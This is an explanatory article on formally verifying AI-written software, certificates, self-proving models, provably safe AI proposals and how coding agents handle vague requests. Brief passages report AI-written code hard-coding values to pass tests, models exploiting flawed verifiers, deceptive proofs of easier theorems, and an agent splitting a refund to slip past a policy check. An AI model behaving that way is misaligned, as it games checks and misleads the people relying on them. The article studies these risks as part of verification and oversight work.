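# From vague instructions to proved software: what AI systems can specify, prove and explain

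## What does it mean to prove that a program is correct?

Formal verification is the use of logic to show that software or hardware does what a precise written statement requires of it. Alan Turing sketched a method for programs in 1949, but for most of the time since, proofs have taken so much work to write that people have verified only small amounts of critical code. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and program code from a written prompt, have revived interest in formal verification. They write code faster than people can review it. In the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, Pant (2026), an engineer who leads verification teams at Amazon Web Services, described coding agents that produce hundreds or thousands of proposed changes a week. The same models can also write proofs, so a user could in principle ask for a program in ordinary language and receive both the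 code and a proof that it works, though the proof's value to the user would depend on exactly what it proves.

A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. The *implementation* is the code that should satisfy it. A *formal proof* is a chain of logical steps, each checkable by machine, showing that the implementation satisfies the specification. A *proof checker* is the program that accepts or rejects the proof. A program is correct only with respect to a given specification. For example, a program that sorts names from A to Z is correct if the specification requires alphabetical order, but incorrect if it requires the reverse.

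### Testing some inputs and proving a statement about all of them

Most programmers convince themselves that a program works by testing it. They run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expected. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare described this habit in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, and his description still fits. The programmer tries particular cases, changes the program when a result is wrong, and after a reasonably wide variety of successes believes that the program will always work.

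Testing doesn't settle the cases that nobody tried, and there are usually a great many of them. A function that takes ten ordinary 64-bit whole numbers has 2^640 possible inputs, a number with 193 digits. A proof can cover every input because it leaves the input unspecified. School algebra shows that (n + 1)² equals n² + 2n + 1 for every n without trying any values, and a program proof argues about "any list" in the same way.

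In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) calls testing and proof complementary. Testing finds many bugs with little effort and increases confidence in a program, but only a proof gives a guarantee. He also worries that AI-written code can pass a fixed set of tests without solving the problem behind them. His example is a C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents, which he says contains hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. A proof about all inputs rules out such a program if the specification is strong enough.

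Hoare also introduced the notation that most later work builds on. He wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if statement P is true before program Q starts, then statement R is true when Q finishes. P is the *precondition*, which the program's user must ensure, and R is the *postcondition*, which the program must then make true.

### An example: the largest element of a list

Suppose someone asks for "the biggest number in this list". An empty list has no biggest number, so the specification needs the precondition that the list is not empty. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and no element of the list exceeds it.

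Both parts of the specification are necessary. Without the requirement that the result be in the list, a program could return any large enough number and satisfy the specification. With both parts, only one answer is possible. The test file *maximum.dfy* from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, includes a short lemma stating this. If two numbers meet the postcondition for the same list, each is in the list, so neither can exceed the other and they must be equal.

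Here is a program for the task, adapted from that file, with its specification at the top. In the code, `|a|` is the length of the list `a`, `:=` assigns a value, `==>` means "implies", and list positions start at 0.

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |a|
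    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The program starts with the first element as the largest so far, then goes through the list and updates the largest whenever it finds a bigger element. The loop is the hard part to prove correct because the list can have any number of elements, so an argument that followed the program pass by pass would have no fixed length.

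The solution is a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny* (Leino, 2017) explains that writing down such a statement reduces reasoning about the whole loop to reasoning about one arbitrary pass. The invariant in the example has three lines: the position `i` stays between 0 and the length of the list, `m` is in the list, and no element before position `i` exceeds `m`. On the list 3, 9, 4, the values change as follows.

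| Moment | i | m | Elements before position i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 3 | none |
| After one pass | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After two passes | 2 | 9 | 3, 9 |
| After three passes | 3 | 9 | 3, 9, 4 |

The table is only a test of one list. For a proof about every list, the author has to meet three obligations.

The invariant must hold at the start, when `i` is 0 and `m` is the first element, which exists because the precondition excludes the empty list. No elements come before position 0, so the claim that none of them exceeds `m` is vacuously true.

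Each pass must preserve the invariant. We assume that it holds when a pass begins and that `i` is less than the length. If the element at position `i` is bigger than `m`, the program sets `m` to that element. The new `m` is in the list, and no earlier element exceeds it because none exceeded the old, smaller `m`. If the element is not bigger, `m` stays the same, and no element up to and including position `i` exceeds it. Either way, the program then adds 1 to `i`, and the invariant holds for one more position.

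When the loop ends, the invariant must imply the postcondition. The loop stops when `i` is no longer less than the length of the list, and by the invariant `i` is never more than the length, so the two are equal. "No element before position `i` exceeds `m`" therefore applies to the whole list, and together with "`m` is in the list" it is the postcondition.

Hoare's rule for loops formalizes this reasoning. In the rule, P is the invariant, B is the condition that keeps the loop going and S is the body of the loop. If P ∧ B {S} P, then P {while B do S} ¬B ∧ P. This means that if one pass preserves the invariant, then any number of passes does, and on exit the invariant is true and the loop condition is false.

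Hoare acknowledged that the rule covers only programs that finish. If we deleted the body of the example's loop, the invariant would still hold after every pass, since nothing changes, but the program would run forever. The usual way to prove that a loop finishes is to name a quantity that shrinks with every pass and cannot fall below zero, here the length minus `i`. Dafny tries to find such a quantity automatically, and the author has to supply one only when that fails.

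The specification does not prescribe a method for finding the answer. *FoVeOOS'11 Competition*, by the research team Toccata, uses a different algorithm for almost the same task, returning the position of a largest element instead of its value. It places a marker at each end of the list and repeatedly moves the marker at the smaller element inward. The precondition is the same, but the invariant is now that no element outside the markers exceeds the larger of the two marked elements. Someone who relies on the proof does not need to know which loop the program uses. Similarly, when Dafny checks code that calls a method, it uses the method's specification and ignores its body.

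### Two families of tools

Somebody has to supply the argument above, and tools differ in how much of it the author must write. *Automated program verifiers*, such as Dafny, Verus and SPARK, require little. The author annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. The tool turns these into *proof obligations*, the logical conditions that must hold, and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a proof without human guidance. Dafny uses a solver called Z3. In the largest-element program, the author contributes only the three invariant lines to the proof.

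The author must, however, write the right annotations and interpret failures. Dafny's tutorial gives two main causes of error messages: the code and the specification disagree, or the solver cannot prove something that is true. Telling them apart can be difficult. One program in the tutorial returns x + y and x − y, with a postcondition that the first is greater than x and the second is less than x. Dafny rightly rejects it because y might be zero or negative. Requiring y to be positive as a precondition fixes this. In another example, a loop counts from 0 up to n, and the author claims that the counter equals n afterwards. The claim is true of the intended program, but Dafny rejects it if the invariant states only that the counter is not negative. Dafny accepts it once the invariant also states that the counter never exceeds n.

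In *proof assistants*, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the user writes the proof, usually with *tactics*, which are commands that break the current goal into simpler ones or prove it outright. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step of the finished proof against the basic rules of the logic. According to Lean's introductory textbook, such proofs typically take much more input from the user, but they can be deeper and more complex than those a solver finds alone.

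For a simple loop, the two ways of working look alike. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* proves that a loop over an array computes the array's sum. The author supplies the invariant that the running total equals the sum of the elements visited so far. Lean then produces the same three goals as in the largest-element example: the invariant is true at the start, each step preserves it, and it implies the desired result at the end. The author can prove them one at a time or call an automated tactic that proves all three.

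Researchers disagree about whether solver-based tools or proof assistants suit AI better. De Moura argues that a solver reports only pass or fail, which gives an AI system no guidance, and that solver-based proofs often break after a software update or a harmless rewording of the specification. He has a stake in Lean because he created it, although he also created the solver Z3. However, Lean's developers admitted in slides from June 2026 that generating proof obligations inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far". They are working on the problem, and report preliminary results in which Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier inside Lean, ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks. Other systems combine the approaches. In *WybeCoder* (2026), from researchers at Meta, an AI agent writes the program and its invariants, a solver attempts the obligations, and the agent proves the rest in Lean.

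### Why the author of a proof need not be trustworthy

Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) recounts how Turing built his 1949 talk on this difference. He compared a program to a long addition. Given only the figures and the total, a checker has to redo the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries. If the person who did the sum also writes down the total of each column, the checker can verify the columns separately. Turing wanted programmers to help in the same way, by attaching statements about the machine's state to points in the program. Somebody else could then check each statement independently.

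In a proof assistant, the kernel is the part that checks proofs. According to Lean's reference manual, it does nothing else, and every tactic must supply it with a complete proof, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. The same is true of an AI system that writes proofs. If it guesses wrongly or misinterprets the problem, it only wastes time, because the kernel will reject any proof with a wrong step.

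Proofs need more careful checking when the author sets out to deceive. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and for high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off environment, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. Without this comparison, an author could prove something easier and present it as the theorem requested. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes an independent checker that can recheck the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original kernel.

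Automated verifiers require more trust at this point, since a Dafny user ordinarily trusts both the verifier and its solver, which are large programs. Neither family eliminates the need for trust. Lean's developers still list the theorem statement in the trusted file, the logic itself, the sealed environment and the checkers among the things that must be sound.

### From request to explanation

A person who asks an AI system for proved software sets off a chain with five links:

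1. The request, in ordinary language: "find the biggest number in this list".
2. The specification, with its precondition and postcondition.
3. The program.
4. The proof that the program meets the specification.
5. The explanation, which tells the person in ordinary language what the system has proved and under which conditions.

A machine can check the program against the specification, because both are formal texts and the proof connects them step by step, but it cannot by itself check that the specification matches the request. The person who wanted the biggest number may have meant its position in the list, or may have expected zero for an empty list. Logic alone cannot determine which reading was intended, so a kernel will accept a valid proof about the wrong one. Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Hoare made the same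 reservation in 1969, when he offered his method for cases where the user's intentions "can be described rigorously".

An AI system can draft the specification, and software can test it on sample inputs to see whether it gives the results the person expects. Pant recommends such tests, or a human review, before anyone generates code. He divides the work so that "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof". This assumes that the human can read a specification. Most people who ask for software cannot, so they will have to judge the specification by an explanation that, like their request, is in ordinary language and that no kernel checks.

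## Which of its own outputs could an AI system prove right?

Besides programs, people ask AI systems for summaries, advice, answers to sums and, increasingly, actions such as paying an invoice. Whether a system could prove any of these right depends on what the proof is about. In the largest-element task, a system might claim that 9 is the largest element of the list 3, 9, 4, or that its program returns the largest element of every non-empty list. Its developer might claim that the neural network behind the system handles every such request correctly. Phrases like "provably correct AI" don't distinguish between these claims. Proving the program correct also proves its answer for 3, 9, 4, but not the other way round. Neither proof establishes what the network will produce for the next request.

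The claim about the network is by far the hardest to prove. A network consists of millions or billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody wrote it with invariants in mind. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day note that research deriving guarantees about a model's performance from its internal workings did not yet scale to the problems and models in their own experiments. Statistical claims are easier to prove. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a way to prove that a model is probably approximately correct, which roughly means that it is accurate on most inputs of a given kind. Such a proof is little help to somebody who needs to know whether the model is right about one particular input. The evidence on AI-written software concerns single outputs and programs, and does not prove the claim about the network.

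### Certificates for single answers

Suppose a system reports that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. It adds three equations:

- 30 = 6 × 5
- 42 = 6 × 7
- 6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42

The equations for 30 and 42 show that 6 divides both numbers. The last equation shows that no larger number does. If a number divides both 30 and 42, it also divides 3 × 30 and 2 × 42, and therefore their difference, 6. A number that divides 6 cannot be larger than 6.

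No wrong answer has equations like these. If the system claimed 12, the equations would fail because 12 does not divide 30. If it claimed 3, it could show that 3 divides both numbers, but it could not write 3 as a multiple of 30 plus or minus a multiple of 42, because every such combination is a multiple of 6. The reader can check all this with some arithmetic, whether the equations came from a textbook method, a neural network or a lucky guess.

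Computer scientists call such evidence a *certificate* or *witness*. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, a certificate that the user then checks. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* gives the example of deciding whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no link joins two points of the same colour. A conventional program only answers yes or no, but a certifying program also supplies the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of points if the answer is no. Such a loop cannot be coloured this way because the colours would have to alternate all the way round.

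Certificates are much older than AI. Mehlhorn traces them back to Euclid's method for greatest common divisors, and he and his colleague Näher made them the design principle of a large software library, LEDA, in 1995. Mehlhorn points out that the user has to understand the checking program and why the certificate is convincing, but not the program that found the answer. The owner of that program could even keep it secret. Certificates therefore suit neural networks well, since nobody fully understands how these networks arrive at an answer.

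### Programs that come with a proof

A certificate for 30 and 42 is no help with the next pair of numbers. Somebody who receives a program wants assurance about all its runs, and Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the supplier should provide it. They considered an operating system that must run code from a source it has no reason to trust. In their scheme, which they called *proof-carrying code*:

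1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example a rule about which parts of memory a program may read or change.
2. The supplier sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver's computer checks the proof against the program and runs the program only if the check succeeds.

In the 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula stresses that the receiver can check the proof quickly, without cryptography or consulting anyone else. The proof concerns what the program does rather than who supplied it, which is what a digital signature would show. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

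The supplier could just as well be an AI system. The scheme requires less than the full proofs of correctness described earlier, though, because a program can follow every rule about memory and still compute the wrong result. But one policy serves for thousands of programs, so experts can spend the time to write it carefully.

### Models that learn to prove their answers

Most answers from AI systems come without a proof that they are correct. A good test score is a poor substitute, because a student using a model that gets 90 per cent of algebra questions right still doesn't know whether a particular answer is among the other 10 per cent. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore trained Self-Proving models, which answer a question and then prove to a checking program that the answer is correct.

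Their work rests on *interactive proofs*, a theory from the 1980s about how a weak but reliable *verifier* can check the claims of a powerful, untrusted *prover*. The model is the prover, and it returns an output y for an input x. In each of a set number of rounds, the verifier sends the model a query and receives a reply. It then accepts or rejects y. People write the verifier by hand for one kind of task and prove that it has two properties.

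*Completeness* means that some honest prover exists that can get every correct answer accepted. *Soundness* means that for every input x, every wrong output y and every prover P,

Pr[the verifier accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s,

where s is a small error probability. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the verifier works.

A verifier is sound if, on every input, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, called the soundness error. A model's *verifiability* β is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer, averaged over inputs drawn from some typical range. At least a fraction β − s of the model's answers must then be correct, since wrong answers can contribute at most s to β. A rejected answer may still be correct, because the model may have failed to prove it. The proportion of accepted answers that are wrong depends on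 the model's reliability as well as on s.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In *Transcript Learning*, the model learns to imitate records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF), the model produces its own exchanges, and training reinforces the accepted ones. RLVF needs no example proofs to copy, but it only works if the model already succeeds sometimes.

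They tested both on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a very small language model (6.3 million parameters). Each proof was a pair of multipliers, like 3 and −2 in the third equation of the example above. The verifier multiplied and added to check that the multipliers gave the claimed answer, and checked that this answer divided both inputs, without asking any questions. It never accepts a wrong answer, so here s = 0. The results on 1,000 new pairs of numbers were as follows.

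| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model had the right answer but no valid proof for more than a third of the pairs, so proving an answer was harder than finding it. RLVF helped, but its one run took over a month on a single graphics processor. Including the first steps of Euclid's method in the training records worked much better, and those runs took about 75 minutes each. The models did more than copy these steps, since they also proved answers for pairs on which Euclid's method needs more steps than the records contained.

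This demonstration uses an easy problem, since ordinary software computes greatest common divisors instantly. Every new kind of task would need its own verifier and trained model. In theory the method works for any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, but nobody has yet shown that models can learn most of these proofs.

The training method has spread, but usually without the guarantee. In November 2024 Lambert and colleagues trained the language model Tülu 3 with "verifiable rewards", a technique that Amit and colleagues regard as an implementation of RLVF. Other groups have since applied it to medicine, computer vision and robotics. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Amit's co-author Paradise (2026) reports that the technique beat an established training method on tests of mathematics and instruction-following, but concedes that the verifiers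 in this work have "rarely been provably sound". Training with an unsound verifier can still improve a model on average, but it gives the user no assurance that a particular answer is correct, and the model may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

Another language model could check answers to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tries this but claims no formal soundness or completeness, because a language model near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones. It instead measures how well the procedure separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), most research that does not use verification for training assumes that whoever checks an answer does so correctly. A system cannot safely certify itself either, because an error in a self-verifying system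 could make it wrongly confirm its own correctness (*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, 2016).

### Which outputs have a standard to check against

All these methods need a definition of a right answer that a machine can apply. A task can have several right answers, as many do. Amit and colleagues extend their definitions to such tasks, and to tasks where an answer only has to be close enough. For example, if someone asks how many prime numbers lie below a given number, the verifier can accept any figure within an agreed distance of the true count. An AI system can't prove its answer right if nobody can state what counts as right or close enough.

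Mathematics has a formal standard of correctness. A statement in a formal language either has a valid proof or doesn't, even if the proof is far too long for anyone to read. Code has such a standard once somebody has written the specification, but summaries, advice and matters of taste do not. A machine can check that a summary stays under 200 words and that every quotation occurs in the original, but whether it kept the important points depends on who is reading it and why. A system that advises on a mortgage could prove that it calculated the monthly payments correctly, but not that the customer should buy the house. Many useful outputs mix provable and unprovable parts in this way, and a proof of the easy part may lead people to trust the rest.

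Compliance with an explicit policy can be proved, as can mathematical results and the correctness of code. For example, an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending payments or changing records, might have to follow the rule "no refund above £500 without a manager's approval". A separate program can check each action against the rule before it takes effect, and engineers can prove that this program applies the rule correctly. They then don't need to prove anything about the agent itself, as long as it can't bypass the check.

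Amazon Web Services sells a similar product. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that the company uses Lean to prove the correctness of the policy language that keeps customers' agents within set limits. Byron Cook, who leads its work on automated reasoning, says the worst failures are silent ones, in which a gap in the policy authorizes an agent to do something its designers never intended. He also claims that formal verification eliminates this risk, but that claim is too strong. Under the refund rule, an agent could pay a customer £900 in two instalments of £450. The checking program would correctly allow both, and a proof about it would reveal no fault unless somebody had stated a limit on the total. The article contains only the company's own account of the product, with no independent test.

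### Accepting work from untrusted AI only with a proof

Some researchers want to extend this approach to everything dangerous that an advanced AI system might do. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. People could therefore take recommendations from an AI system they neither understand nor trust, as long as they carried out only the actions that came with a proof of safety. This would apply the idea of proof-carrying code to physical devices, so that DNA synthesis machines would not operate and drones would not fly without such a proof.

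*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a more general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Developers of systems above some threshold of risk or capability would have to supply this guarantee themselves, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do.

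Ordinary program verification also relies on a model, but an easy one, because people designed programming languages and can write down their rules exactly. Critics of the proposal object that nobody can do the same for the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used formal tools to rule out design errors in a computer that guided it. Their proof did not cover the descent itself, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in that computer. Biology is even harder to model, and a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of its effects on the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers considered it an achievement to simulate 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simplified cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the demand to asking for a thousand years of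 progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to produce verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

An older objection is that the model a proof relies on may be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

Defenders reply that known physics already accounts for everything people ordinarily encounter, and that engineers need not verify arbitrary machines, since they can design new ones with the proof in mind. The point about design is good and also applies to software. The appeal to physics is weaker, because having the equations does not make it feasible to calculate what a virus will do to a patient. The calculation would also have to start from a sufficiently detailed description of the patient's condition.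 Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty about starting conditions and propose to handle it with cautious assumptions. The proof would then establish only that the risk stays below some bound, which would be only as trustworthy as the assumptions.

The proposal is much more plausible when defenders limit it to digital infrastructure, namely software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secret keys to a specified class of attackers. Even there, proving that a program resists attack is easier than proving that it will do no harm elsewhere. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database, and no proof could rule that out without a model of the other system.

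The makers of a DNA synthesis machine could still prove the more modest claim that its control software produces only sequences on an approved list, without having to model the human body. Biologists would have to decide what goes on the list, and the proof would not show whether they had decided well.

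## Can AI systems work out what a vague instruction means?

Before anyone can prove a program correct, someone has to find out what the user wants it to do, and users rarely say so in full. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every number that repeats, giving 1, 3, 4. According to Lahiri, a language model typically writes a program that keeps one copy, which is wrong if the user wanted the second result.

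### Ambiguous, underspecified and mistaken instructions

An *ambiguous* instruction can be read in more than one way. One task in *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of deliberately vague programming problems, asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. An *underspecified* instruction leaves out details that the program needs. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request to sort a list without specifying ascending or descending order. A *mistaken* instruction may be clear and complete, but the person would not want the result if they saw it. For example, a shop owner might tell an AI agent to delete every customer whose name appears earlier in the list, and so lose the record of a man who shares his father's name.

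Many requests are both ambiguous and underspecified, and researchers often use "ambiguous" for both. Mistakes are a separate problem, because asking a user what her wording means won't reveal a mistake if she is sure of what she wants. Mistakes are easier to catch when they lead to a contradiction. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a database request for statistics about schools in northern California that names schools in southern California. No program can satisfy both parts, so an agent that notices the conflict has a reason to ask.

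### Sixteen ways to remove duplicate customers

Suppose the shop owner writes "remove duplicate customers from the list". Whoever writes the program has to make at least four choices:

- match customers by email address or by name
- ignore the difference between capital and small letters, or not
- keep the first record of each customer or the last
- keep the list in its present order or sort it by name

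Each choice has two options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible programs. Four yes/no questions are enough if each settles a different choice, because each answer halves the number of candidates, from 16 to 8, then 4, 2 and 1. No yes/no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the candidates.

The owner may not understand a question about "case-sensitive matching". It is often easier to show her a small list and ask what should happen to it. Here is one with five records.

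| Record | Name | Email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zoe Hart | zoe@mail.com |
| 2 | Zoe Hart | hart@work.com |
| 3 | Raj Nair | sales@shop.com |
| 4 | Ann Lee | sales@shop.com |
| 5 | ann lee | SALES@shop.com |

The agent could start with records 1 and 2 alone and ask whether both should stay. The eight programs that match by email keep both, and the eight that match by name keep only one, so the answer settles the first choice without any mention of matching. The owner could also write out the result she wants. If that result contains only record 2, she has shown that she wants to match by name and keep the last record, which leaves four programs.

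The full list separates all 16 programs. The next table gives the records that each kind of program keeps.

| Matching rule | Keep the first | Keep the last |
|---|---|---|
| Email, capitals matter | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Email, ignoring capitals | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Name, capitals matter | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Name, ignoring capitals | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 5 |

The eight results are all different. Sorting alphabetically would change each of them, because Zoe Hart would move from first to last. An owner who writes out the correct result for these five records therefore settles all four choices.

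This works only if the 16 programs include the one the owner wants. Lahiri's other reading of "remove duplicates", which drops every customer who appears more than once, adds a third option to "first or last" and raises the number of programs to 24. Suppose the owner wants this third option, but the agent has only the original 16 programs. The agent asks whether both Zoe Harts should stay, and she says no. It then asks whether the first should stay, and she says no again, so it wrongly concludes that she wants to keep the last. If she had instead written out the result she wanted, an empty list, the agent would have detected that it was missing a reading, because none of the 16 programs produces that result.

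### Looking, asking and comparing candidates

The easiest way to settle a choice is to follow convention and the surrounding code. If the shop's database already prevents two accounts from having the same email address, the agent has good evidence that the email address identifies a customer. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. The Claude models asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, some of them about details it could have looked up, but obtained hardly any more information than Claude Sonnet 4.

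Exploring also helps an agent notice gaps in a request. In an experiment by Trinh and colleagues on database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the written request. Existing code is limited evidence of what the owner wants, though, because it shows what the software does now, which she may want to change.

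Where looking does not settle the matter, the agent can ask. This depends on the model noticing that it has made an assumption, which is difficult if one reading seems obvious. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect vagueness by generating several programs and comparing what they do. ClarifyGPT, one of the early systems, works as follows:

1. A language model writes some test inputs, and ClarifyGPT varies them to obtain many more.
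2. The model writes several programs for the same request.
3. ClarifyGPT runs all the programs on the same inputs. If they give identical outputs, it treats the request as clear.
4. If the outputs differ, the model compares the programs, looks for the gap in the request that explains the difference, and asks the user about it.
5. The model adds the answers to the request and writes the final program.

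Mu and colleagues tried this with ten participants on a set of short Python problems. GPT-4 solved 81 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, up from 71 per cent.

TiCoder, which researchers at Microsoft first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), shows the user a sample input and output instead of a question in words. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how it chooses the sample. A language model generates candidate programs and candidate tests, each test being an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test. If p programs pass a test and f programs fail it, the test scores

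min(p, f) / max(p, f),

and TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score. For the shop owner, the proposal that both Zoe Harts should stay scores 8/8 = 1. A proposed result for the full list of five records scores only 1/15, because just one program produces it and a "no" would eliminate only that program.

The user replies that the output is right, that it is wrong, or that the program need not handle that input, for example a negative number given to a square root function. In one version she can also correct the output. TiCoder then discards the programs that conflict with her answer and picks the next test. The tests she approved stay with the program, so they can also catch errors in later changes.

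Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, who had to judge whether AI-written code was correct. Lahiri, a co-author, reports that the share of correct judgements rose from 40 to 84 per cent and that the participants found the work less demanding. In a larger experiment without people, TiCoder raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by an average of about 46 percentage points within five rounds of questions. The reference solution answered those questions, so real users, who can be confused or wrong, would probably gain less.

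Two candidate programs can disagree because one of them has a bug, so ClarifyGPT may ask about a request that was already clear. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with possible questions instead. For each question, a language model writes two plausible answers and three programs based on each answer. CONTRA runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs and counts an output only if two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. It keeps the question if the two answers then lead to different outputs on at least one input. "Should Ann Lee and ann lee count as the same customer?" would pass this check, but a question about which sorting method to use would fail because the owner gets the same list either way.

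The CONTRA paper reports a test on ClarifyCodeBench, for which human annotators listed the questions that each task requires. With a limit of five questions per task and averaged over four models, 45 per cent of CONTRA's questions were on the annotators' list, compared with 17 per cent of ClarifyGPT's. CONTRA found only 38 per cent of the listed questions, though this was more than ClarifyGPT's 28 per cent.

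### Whether models notice a gap, and how much the answers help

Widely used tests of AI programming give clear and complete instructions, as *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) points out, so high scores on them do not show whether a model can deal with vague ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues built one of the first tests of this on realistic software. They took 500 reports of faults and missing features in real Python projects and had GPT-4o shorten them, which removed details such as error messages. Coding agents then worked from the full report, from the short report alone, or from the short report and the answers to questions they put to GPT-4o, which simulated a user who had read the full report.

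Every model solved more problems when it could question the simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had when given the full reports, and Llama 3.1, the weakest model, reached 54 per cent of its own. However, the researchers had instructed the agents to ask questions, because they almost never did so otherwise.

A second experiment gave the agents a mixture of full and short reports and let them decide whether to ask questions. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none about 44 per cent of the short reports. When it was told that questions were critical to success, that figure fell to 18 per cent, and it asked needless questions about only 3 per cent of the full reports. No other model did as well. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any prompt, while Llama 3.1, with moderate encouragement, asked questions about 95 per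 cent of the full reports.

These models are now old, but tests from 2026 show similar problems in newer ones. Annotators deleted one to three details, 1.65 on average, from each of the 419 tasks in ClarifyCodeBench. GPT-5 asked an average of 0.70 questions per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29. GPT-5 solved 41 per cent of the vague tasks when it could ask questions, and 53 per cent of the tasks with nothing deleted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not ask more questions when it was allowed to reason at length before answering.

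Whether a model asked the right question also depended on what the task left out. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning always asked about missing rules for rounding numbers. When a task omitted how to compare items or break ties, even the best of the five asked the right question only 12.5 per cent of the time. Some types of gap probably had few cases, since these figures are so round. Removing duplicate customers requires rules of this second kind, for deciding which records count as the same and which one should stay, so it is probably a hard case for a model that has to notice the gap unaided.

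Trinh and colleagues made their 300 tasks harder by giving each three to five gaps, in the form of missing information, ambiguous wording or contradictions. Most become apparent only once the agent has started to explore. A simulated person answers questions about these gaps and dismisses all other questions as irrelevant. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid at least $4,000 each. There is no limit on how long the agent can question a simulated client, but it must then write the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every test.

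| Test | Model | No answers | Agent can ask | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 39% | 91% |
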